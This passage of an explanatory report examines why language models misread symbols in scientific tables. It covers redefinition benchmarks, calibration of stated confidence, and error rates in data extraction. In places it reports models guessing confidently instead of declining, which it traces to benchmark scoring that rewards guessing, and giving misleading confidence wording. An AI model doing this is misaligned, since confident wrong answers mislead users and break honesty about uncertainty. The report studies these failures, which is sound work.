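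The power was lowest for ordinary internet footage (median 0.42) and usually highest for clips with the background removed (median 0.93), probably because a familiar background suggests how large things really are, so the model relies less on the length in the prompt. The 0.7 shows that a model can use a stated fact and still use it too little, but the task is too different for 0.7 to serve as an estimate of w for symbols.

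Some evidence about words also comes from a 2026 experiment by Wang, described in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how models translate familiar words with new definitions. Wang gave models new definitions of English words and found that the old associations still affected the probability the models assigned to each answer. In the formula's terms, the new definitions had not removed the prior.

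### Giving π a new value

The most direct way to test how strongly a symbol's familiar meaning influences a model is to change that meaning and see what the model does. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning entries, *Redefine*, had 1,244 questions that changed the meaning of common symbols, for instance by setting π to 462. People found this easy, agreeing with the intended answer to every question in a sample.

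McKenzie and colleagues attribute the models' difficulty to a conflict between what they learned in training and what the prompt contains. Larger models seemed to rely more on their training. In another winning task, the model had to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. On several of the winning tasks, however, even larger models did better again.

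Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, ran a larger test of the same idea on 19 models, the newest from early 2025. They changed the values of 15 constants, including π, the electric constant ε₀ and the Boltzmann constant k. They either assigned a new number or replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant. If the Boltzmann constant becomes 80, for example, the energy E = kT at 300 kelvin should be 24,000 joules. A model that answers 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules has used the real value. Stringli and colleagues call this "anchoring".

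On the hardest questions, the larger models in two families anchored more often. These are the counts for 15 questions in which one constant replaced another of a very different size:

| Model | Correct with the normal constants | Old answer after the change, written freely | Old answer after the change, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
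| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 11 | 10 |

A model has to be able to work out the normal answer before it can wrongly repeat it, which explains part of the increase but not all of it. In free answers, the largest Llama model got 11 questions right with the normal constants and then gave the old answer 8 times, while the middle one got 12 right and then gave the old answer 5 times. The two larger Llama models had higher counts in multiple choice, where the old answer was one of the options.

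Some of the questions are also a little unfair. After redefining π as Planck's constant, the researchers asked for the surface area of the Earth and expected the model to use the new π in the formula for a sphere. Someone could reasonably reply that the Earth stays the same size however we redefine π.

The easier questions mention the constant directly, so they are a better comparison for a symbol in a table. When the constant had a new and absurd value, such as −10 for π, Llama 3 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never gave the old answer in free responses to these questions. But when one constant replaced another and the models were asked only for the constant's first digit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the old answer in 5 of 15 cases and Llama in 4. The cable table is more like this second situation, because k has two established meanings and the more common one is wrong.

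### What newer models do

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. Judging by the percentages, seven of the problems redefined a familiar operator or component. Claude and ChatGPT each got six of those seven right, and Gemini got five.

One problem redefined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B". It asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where + means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct under the normal definition. Claude used the new definition here, but in another problem it rejected a definition that made a NAND gate behave like an AND gate. The test had only seven problems, so one answer changes a score by 14 percentage points and the results can't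 be used to rank the models. They do show that models from late 2025 still make this error.

*Code over Words* (2026) tested models on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the rules are written as text and can change during play. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when a rule such as "lava is safe" contradicted what they had learned.

Other evidence on the page can also override a definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested instructions that gave one everyday word the meaning of another, in 870 combinations. Sentences that used the word in its usual sense had little effect on how the model understood it. But an odd use of the word that supported a third meaning could override the instructions. A table might create a similar conflict if a misprint made its values fit a different quantity from the one in the caption.

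### Familiar facts in tables

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested whether models use a table's contents when they contradict what the models know. Their benchmark, ContraTable, pairs a database of football transfers with a second version that has the same structure but false values for facts a model may have learned, such as the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs, and players' heights and dates of birth. They asked the same 214 questions about both versions, and the prompt told the models to use only the tables.

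The 61 easiest questions require only one row of one table, for example to find the capital of a country. Another 79 require the model to connect tables, for example to find the capital of the country whose citizenship a player holds. The remaining 74 take several steps, such as working out which club a player belonged to on a certain date and whether that club's country was on the same continent as the player's own. GPT-4o graded each answer together with a short explanation.

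For four of the ten models, the percentages of correct answers with true and then false facts were:

| Model | One table | Connected tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

The three newer models had almost no trouble reading a false value out of a single table, but they made more mistakes when they had to carry that value through further steps. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 57 correct answers to 43 on the hardest questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only four. Both are among their makers' smaller, cheaper models.

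Wang and Liu attribute the drop to models falling back on what they know about the real world. They read explanations for answers that had changed and found this in many of them. But they have not yet counted how many wrong answers match the true facts, and they did not test what the models would say without tables, so some of the drop could have other causes.

ContraTable replaces individual values in its tables, which may also make the effect larger. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* describes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models accepted a surprising answer more readily from a newly written passage than from an old passage with one name replaced. Replacing individual values is more like replacing one name than writing a new passage.

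ContraTable changes facts about football and leaves the column headings alone, so it doesn't test symbols, but the comparison is still useful. Reading "k is the dielectric constant" in a caption and applying it to the column below is not much harder than answering a question about a single table. Without the caption, the model has to recall how well plastics conduct heat, compare that with the values in the column, and reject the usual meaning of k. That is more like the questions with several steps, where even the newer models made more mistakes.

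### Which explanation fits the cable table?

Poor perception fits badly, because Gemma-2-9b-it, the model that explained the cable table, reads only text and received the right letter.

Missing context is a much better explanation, but it explains only why the model had to guess. A strong prior would explain why it guessed thermal conductivity, and the model probably has one for k because engineers so often use the letter that way.

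The model may also have given too little weight to the context it did have, but this is harder to tell. To an engineer, the tan δ column and the size of the k values are strong clues. But a small model that hasn't learned how well PVC conducts heat can't use the k values as a clue, so the result would be the same as if it had given them no weight.

One could ask the model about the thermal conductivity of PVC in a separate conversation. A correct answer would mean that it had learned this information but didn't use it. A similar failure occurred in the experiments with video clips, where two models had learned the relevant physical law but did not apply it when the answer had to be in real units.

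A stronger model might not notice that the definition is missing either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models faulty definitions of technical terms and asked whether they were correct. None of the models caught the fault in 69 of the definitions, 62 of which lacked a piece of information. In another 78 cases, both models that reason at length before answering accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The reasoning models probably overlooked the missing information because they knew the terms well enough to fill it in themselves.

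Restoring the title would probably have helped, but perhaps not every time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about the same size as Gemma-2-9b-it and came out the same summer, got some of ContraTable's easiest questions wrong even though the answers were in the table. It missed 7 of 61 when the facts were true and 19 when they were false.

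## Why does the wrong explanation sound as sure as a right one?

The model that explained the cable table called 5.8 "the thermal conductivity of Polyvinyl Chloride (PVC)". It could have written the same words if the column had contained thermal conductivities. A language model can produce a clear, complete sentence whether or not it has the facts, but readers often take such a sentence as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

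### Fluency, stated confidence and probability

Language models write very fluently because grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout their training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts these patterns with facts such as a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. A model that lacks such a fact can still write a fluent sentence containing a made-up date.

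Stated confidence is any wording that shows certainty or doubt, such as "likely", or a percentage if the user asks for one. The model generates this wording the same way as the rest of its answer, so it can be wrong too.

The third thing is the probability the model computes, which readers usually don't see. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. When it names k, it might give "thermal" 55% and "relative" 40%. Many programs take the most probable token, so 55% produces the same sentence as 99%. Other programs choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. "Thermal" then appears in about 55 runs out of 100, and the sentence sounds no more hesitant than it would at 99%.

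The probability of a particular wording also differs from the probability of the claim. "k is the thermal conductivity" and "k shows how well the material conducts heat" mean the same thing, so their probabilities should be added together. Researchers often address this by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers agree in meaning.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be well calibrated in the probabilities it assigns to its answers but poorly calibrated in the confidence it expresses in words.

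### A true definition next to a false label

For impregnated paper, the model wrote three sentences about k. The first, that 3.5 is the paper's thermal conductivity, is false. The second is a correct textbook definition of thermal conductivity. The third is "A higher k value means the material conducts heat more readily." This is true wherever k means thermal conductivity but false in this table, where PVC has the highest k and is one of the worst conductors of heat.

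A correct definition of thermal conductivity isn't evidence that k means thermal conductivity in this column. Once the model had written "thermal conductivity", it would almost certainly have defined the term the same way whether the label was right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, something equally probable in both cases should leave the reader's estimate unchanged, so a reader who looks up the definition and finds it correct has no more reason to trust the first sentence. A unit of W/(m·K) in the heading would be evidence, because it is much more probable if the label is right.

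The repetition over six rows adds no evidence either, because the model had the first label in its context when it wrote the others. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's.

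### Why models guess

Sobhan and Haque's prompt required an explanation of every row, so the model could hardly leave k unexplained. But models also guess when they are free to decline. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three said that it didn't know or asked where the letters came from.

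*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, traces confident wrong answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its error rate on a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a rough minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

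This result doesn't fit the cable table well. The symbol k commonly stands for thermal conductivity, and the model probably lacked this manual's definition. Kalai and colleagues say their theory leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt.

Their argument about the second stage fits better. After pretraining, developers refine their models and compare them on benchmarks, which usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the score under this rule, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises it on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong.

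They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it should have before answering. A guess then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for instance, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 70% chance of being right then earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. (The 2025 version misprints this penalty as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.) The same calculation for other cases gives:

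| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point off (t = 0.5) | 3 points off (t = 0.75) | 9 points off (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A penalty for mistakes works only if the model estimates p accurately. In the invented example of how a model chooses a meaning for k, the model gave thermal conductivity a probability of 88% when the context didn't help. With a three-point penalty, it would still answer, and its answer would be wrong for the cable table.

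OpenAI uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate how ordinary scoring favours guessing. Its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

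Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt helps, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Newer models vary widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. That share was 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, so a model doesn't need much factual knowledge to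 decline when it should.

Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks, but experiments on training are consistent with their explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that after pretraining, even the small ones were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but further training could make them overconfident. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, worsens calibration when the reward, like the score on an ordinary benchmark, depends only on whether the answer is right.

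### How often stated confidence is right

*SciPredict* (2026), by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments were all published after March 2025, and the models couldn't search the web. Fifteen models and a group of human experts predicted each outcome and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They also rated how feasible it was to predict the outcome without doing the experiment.

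The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence or feasibility ratings.

When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average, but the models' confidence ratings stayed roughly the same. The models also did better on questions that the human experts rated as feasible, so the questions did contain signs of their difficulty, but the models' confidence ratings didn't reflect them.

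Sehwag and colleagues then had a language model sort the wrong answers by type of error. On average, 43.6% of them showed "false certainty", meaning a confidence of 4 or 5 in a wrong prediction. Predicting an experiment's result is much harder than naming a column, so we can't infer from this figure how often a table parser is confidently wrong.

Questions about tables are closer to the cable case. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Voss asked five models 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia and had them give their confidence as a percentage. The last column below is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

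| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its percentages were almost useless because it gave nearly every answer close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also overconfident, but it tended to give its wrong answers lower percentages. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and the questions are about finding and combining values, so Voss's results don't show how confident newer models are when they interpret a symbol.

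### What a "likely" is worth

Ordinary explanations rarely include percentages and use hedging words instead. In the cable example, the model hedged on tan δ and PPP but not on k. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

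A model might use "perhaps" differently from a person but still use it consistently, so Liu and Cohan estimated what each hedge meant for each model. They asked the model the same question repeatedly and took the share of new answers that didn't contradict a sentence as the model's confidence in that sentence. They then averaged the confidence over all the model's sentences with "perhaps" to get the word's value for that model.

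Different hedges had similar values, and those values changed between question sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's hedge values were off by an average of 0.11 for new questions of the same kind and 0.26 for questions from another set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's values were steadier, off by 0.08 and 0.12.

Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, partly because sentences with no hedge kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, a reader can learn much less from which hedge a sentence uses than from whether it has one.

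### What readers conclude

Readers can't see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, while others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

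In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. When participants misjudged an answer to a multiple-choice question, it was mostly because they trusted the model too much.

A second experiment varied how sure the model's answers sounded (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for the short ones. People trusted the longer explanations more but became no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, too small a difference to count as evidence that either was better.

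The participants did trust "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, since people can know that a model is unsure without knowing the right answer.

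Most of the participants weren't experts in the subjects, and they weren't allowed to look up the trivia answers. An engineer with the manual open should do better, although Sobhan and Haque missed the mistake in their own example. A long explanation of k could therefore make a reader more confident without giving them a better reason to believe it.

### What repeated answers reveal

The models' AUROCs in that experiment show that a model can contain useful information about its errors that its words don't convey. Someone who sees only the text can recover some of this information by asking the question again. If a model calls k thermal conductivity in three runs and relative permittivity in two, the disagreement is a sign that its explanation may be wrong, which a reader couldn't tell from any one of the five answers.

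Voss checked whether a model's answers about tables were consistent in two ways. The first was to ask the same question five times, with some randomness in the answers. The second was to ask it once for each of four versions of the same table, written in Markdown, HTML and two other formats. A model that understands the table should give the same answer for every version, since only the format changes. More than 85% of answers were correct when all four agreed, compared with fewer than 40% when fewer than three agreed.

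On the Wikipedia questions, comparing formats raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78, though Voss tested this on only 500 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated percentages did slightly better than comparing formats. On 836 harder questions, repeating the question or changing the format gave AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86, while asking models for a percentage or whether their answer was correct gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77.

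Withholding answers based on this signal also removes some correct ones. In the SimpleQA experiment with Gemini 3 Pro and the three other models, Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two replies were inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark would count it as a decline. When the prompt stated a penalty for mistakes, the same method raised every model's score.

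### Wrong every time

Repeating a question doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time. A strong prior about what k means could easily cause this. In the invented example without useful context, thermal conductivity was seven times as probable as permittivity. If the model chooses in those proportions, the chance of getting thermal conductivity 15 times in a row is 0.875¹⁵, or about 13%. But researchers often lower a setting called temperature, which makes the more probable tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 7 to 1 become 49 to 1 (assuming the choice depends on a single token). The chance of 15 such answers then rises to 74%, even though the model's underlying probability hasn't changed.

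In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied real errors of this kind at that temperature. They counted an error as "self-consistent" if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. For each of four models, they measured how well several methods told wrong answers from right ones on trivia and science questions.

One method, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. It worked well on errors that varied, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

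A model can make such errors even when it knows the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the error rate on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these mistakes even though they answered correctly when asked about the same facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a frequent association outweighing the decisive fact. A familiar meaning of k could outweigh the values in its column in the same way.

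The internal probabilities can mislead in these cases too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that knew the right answer but gave wrong answers that had high probability and little variation. According to *HACK* (2025), when models gave wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

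Tan and colleagues got better results by training a small network, called a probe, to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. On self-consistent errors, it scored between 0.69 and 0.86. Adding the activity of a second model raised the range to between 0.79 and 0.93. This helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

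Different models might share more mistakes about symbols than about trivia. Engineers write k for thermal conductivity, for example, and most models have probably learned that habit from much the same books and papers.

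## How often do models get quantities and units in scientific tables wrong?

Sobhan and Haque's parser copied twelve numbers from the cable table and gave six of them the wrong meaning. That could be a perfect score or a complete failure, depending on what a tester counts:

| What the tester counts | Result for the cable table |
|---|---|
| Numbers copied correctly | 12 of 12 |
| Numbers attached to the right quantity | 6 of 12 |
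| Symbols in the headings interpreted correctly | 1 of 2 |
| Tables explained without a mistake | 0 of 1 |

Most published tests count something like what the first or second row describes, and they rarely separate misread symbols from wrong or missing values. Error rates for symbol misreading are therefore scarce, even though error rates for extracting scientific data are easy to find.

### A separate count of wrong names

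*Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) contains one of the few counts that keep names apart from values. The researchers extracted properties of polymers from full papers automatically, picked 120 of the records at random and checked each part by hand:

| Part of the record | Correct out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Which sample the number belongs to | 120 |
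| Name of the property | 109 |
| Value | 113 |
| Unit | 113 |
| Everything | 101 |

Names were wrong most often, in 9% of the records, but the difference between 11 mistakes and 7 could easily be due to chance. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong names could be from about 5% to 16%.

Some of the 11 names were probably vague rather than false. The researchers' list of errors includes "underspecified property labels", which would cover writing "strength" for tensile strength. The records came from running text as well as tables, so 9% isn't the rate at which models misread table symbols. But it suggests that wrong names can be about as common as wrong values. If so, a test that checks only values would miss many errors.

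### Nineteen papers on alloys

*LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) tested models on 19 papers about alloys, with 1,426 measurements in total. Character-recognition software converted the papers to text, with the tables in Markdown and the figures left out. The models had to write Python code listing each material, how the researchers had made it and everything they had measured.

The models also had to choose the name of each quantity from a fixed list, because papers can use the same term for different measurements. Fracture strain, for example, is how much a sample's length has changed when it breaks. One of the papers measured it by squeezing samples and another by pulling them. The two results aren't comparable, but a model that copies each paper's wording will store both under the same name. Chong and Colindres therefore give each quantity a canonical identifier, one fixed name to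 which they map every other term for it. The identifier for fracture strain measured by squeezing is `fracture_strain_compression`.

Sundaram and colleagues describe how software may record a material's intended composition as its measured one, or treat a value measured under particular conditions as a fixed property of the material.

Canonical identifiers remove ambiguity from the database but not from the paper. If the list of identifiers contains both relative permittivity and thermal conductivity, a model reading a column headed k still has to choose between them. Software can reject a name that isn't on the list, but it will accept the wrong choice here because both names are on it.

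These are the models' scores for extracting measurements:

| Model | Called directly | As a command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | not tested |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.52 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.61 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version as agent) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The score is an F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true measurements that it found:

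F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scoring program matches an extracted measurement to a true one only if both are the same kind of quantity. It then compares their values and units, and finally details such as temperature. If a model labels a compressive strength as a tensile strength, the program counts one true measurement as missing and one answer as wrong.

The F1 alone doesn't show how often that happened. If a paper contains 100 measurements, a model scores 0.71 whether it extracts all of them and misnames 29, or omits 45 and gets the other 55 completely right.

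Chong and Colindres also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for one property at a time, and it did much better:

| Property | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickers hardness | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ultimate strength, pulling | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Ultimate strength, squeezing | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Fracture strain, pulling | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Fracture strain, squeezing | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

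Hardness is the only one of the five properties without separate pulling and squeezing versions, and it has by far the highest precision. For the other four, the model found nearly all the true values, but about one in six of its answers was wrong. We would expect this pattern if the model sometimes recorded squeezing results as pulling results, or the reverse. Chong and Colindres don't list the wrong answers, though, and some could have another cause, such as values quoted from earlier work.

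Chong and Colindres describe one mistake of this kind by KnowMat2, a system that uses several language models in turn. It correctly extracted an alloy's yield strength under the name "Yield Strength". A later model then chose the identifier for yield strength in tension, although the test had compressed the sample. They conclude that a model should choose the identifier while extracting the value, when it has the surrounding text. The cable parser had a similar weakness, because the model that explained the table received only the table.

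Some papers mislabel quantities. One of the 19 papers lists fracture strains from compression tests as "plastic strain". Another has a column headed "fracture strain", but its graphs show that the values are the strain at the highest stress, before the sample broke. Because the models are tested without the figures, the official answer is still "fracture strain", and a model that named the quantity correctly would lose points.

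The answer key probably contains other mistakes too. One person extracted the data, and AI models later found dozens of errors that people had missed after reading each paper several times. Older databases may be worse. Eighteen of the papers are also in MPEA, a hand-compiled database, and only 87.4% of the measured values match between MPEA and the answer key. That comparison ignores the names of the quantities, because MPEA stores both kinds of fracture strain as one property.

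### Band gaps in 200 papers

*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* includes an error category close to symbol misreading. Ning, Li and colleagues used five tools, in twelve versions, to look for band gaps in 200 randomly chosen papers. A band gap is the energy an electron in a semiconductor or insulator needs before it can carry current, usually given in electronvolts (eV). The researchers themselves found 220 band gaps in 37 of the papers, including 82 in tables.

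The tools did badly. The best version, which used the model Qwen2.5 14B, found 20% of the band gaps, and 43% of its answers were right. Ning and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of all twelve versions into seven classes, allowing up to two classes for each answer:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| The number is in the paper but is not a band gap | 461 |
| The material is in the paper, but the paper gives no band gap for it | 394 |
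| The description of the material is incomplete | 294 |
| The material or the number is not in the paper | 265 |
| The value has lost a qualifier, such as the "~" in "~1.45 eV" | 114 |
| The unit is wrong, such as eV instead of meV | 40 |
| Two materials have each other's values | 14 |

The twelve versions gave 1,126 wrong answers in total. About 41% of them presented some other number as a band gap. Less than 4% had the wrong unit, perhaps because authors nearly always give band gaps in electronvolts.

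These percentages mostly reflect one old model, Llama 2 13B from 2023. The three versions that used it produced 712 of the 1,126 wrong answers. Ning and colleagues call the model ineffective for the task and exclude it from parts of their analysis, but the table's counts include it.

The task also differs from explaining a table. These tools searched for a specified quantity and accepted the wrong number for it, while the cable parser assigned the right number to the wrong quantity. The two errors can look much the same in a database.

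Newer software still makes such mistakes. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) describes a system that collects electro-optic coefficients, which measure how strongly an electric field changes a crystal's refractive index. For cadmium telluride, the system recorded a coefficient of 110 picometres per volt. It had taken the number from ⟨110⟩, the name of the crystal direction along which the samples in the source paper had been split. The researchers traced the mistake because 110 was far above any value reported for that material.

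Layout also affected the results. Ning and colleagues ran every tool on the published version and the preprint of each paper, which had nearly the same contents. The best tool had an F1 of 27% on the published papers and 18% on the preprints.

### When the prompt defines the symbols

Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached much higher accuracy in *From Papers to Property Tables*, with a newer model and a far more detailed prompt. They used Gemini 3 Pro to extract data from 30 papers on spall strength, the tension at which a metal tears apart inside after a violent impact. For each experiment, the model filled in up to 37 fields, such as the metal, its density and the impact speed.

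Four of the fields are stresses that share the letter σ: σy, σHEL, σpeak and σsp. The prompt defined the symbols and abbreviations, gave a rule for resolving ambiguous ones, and included unit conversions and the formulas that connect the quantities.

The model first looked for each value in the text and tables. If it found nothing, it tried to calculate the value from others in the paper, and it read values off graphs only as a last resort. These are the results for 11,967 data points:

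| Source of the value | Correct |
|---|---|
| Text or tables | 94.9% |
| Calculation | 92.0% |
| Graphs | 83.5% |
| All | 94.7% |

The paper's own counts give an overall accuracy of about 94%, slightly lower than the figure it reports. Accuracy was below 90% for only three of the 30 papers, mainly because the model had to take many of their values from graphs. Accuracy also dropped when a paper had more than about 500 values to extract.

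The 94.7% isn't directly comparable to the F1 of 0.71 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored on LitXBench. Rameshbabu and colleagues counted a blank as correct if the paper didn't contain the value, whereas an F1 gives no credit for correct blanks. They also gave the model its 37 fields in advance and refined the prompt over several rounds of testing, and they don't mention using a separate set of papers for the final test.

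Rameshbabu and colleagues describe most of the errors as omissions or small numerical differences, and they don't count wrong quantities separately. But even a defined symbol can be ambiguous if its definition is less specific than the table. When they gave the same papers and prompt to Claude Opus 4.5, it and Gemini chose different columns from one table. The prompt had a single field for u_HEL, the speed of the metal's surface at the point where it begins to deform permanently, but the paper gave a lower and an upper value. Gemini chose the lower value and Claude the upper, and the researchers consider both choices defensible.

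The models agreed on 89.3% of the values from text and tables but only 47.8% of those from graphs. They may share some mistakes, so values they agreed on could still be wrong.

The results show that a model from late 2025 can fill in a large scientific table quite accurately after experts have defined the symbols. Rameshbabu and colleagues didn't run the prompt without those definitions, so we don't know how much of the accuracy depends on them.

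### Are scientific tables harder than other tables?

Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs*, compared how well language models handle scientific tables and tables from Wikipedia and company reports. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and several open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TableEval, their collection of 3,017 tables. The models scored up to 34% higher on the non-scientific tables.

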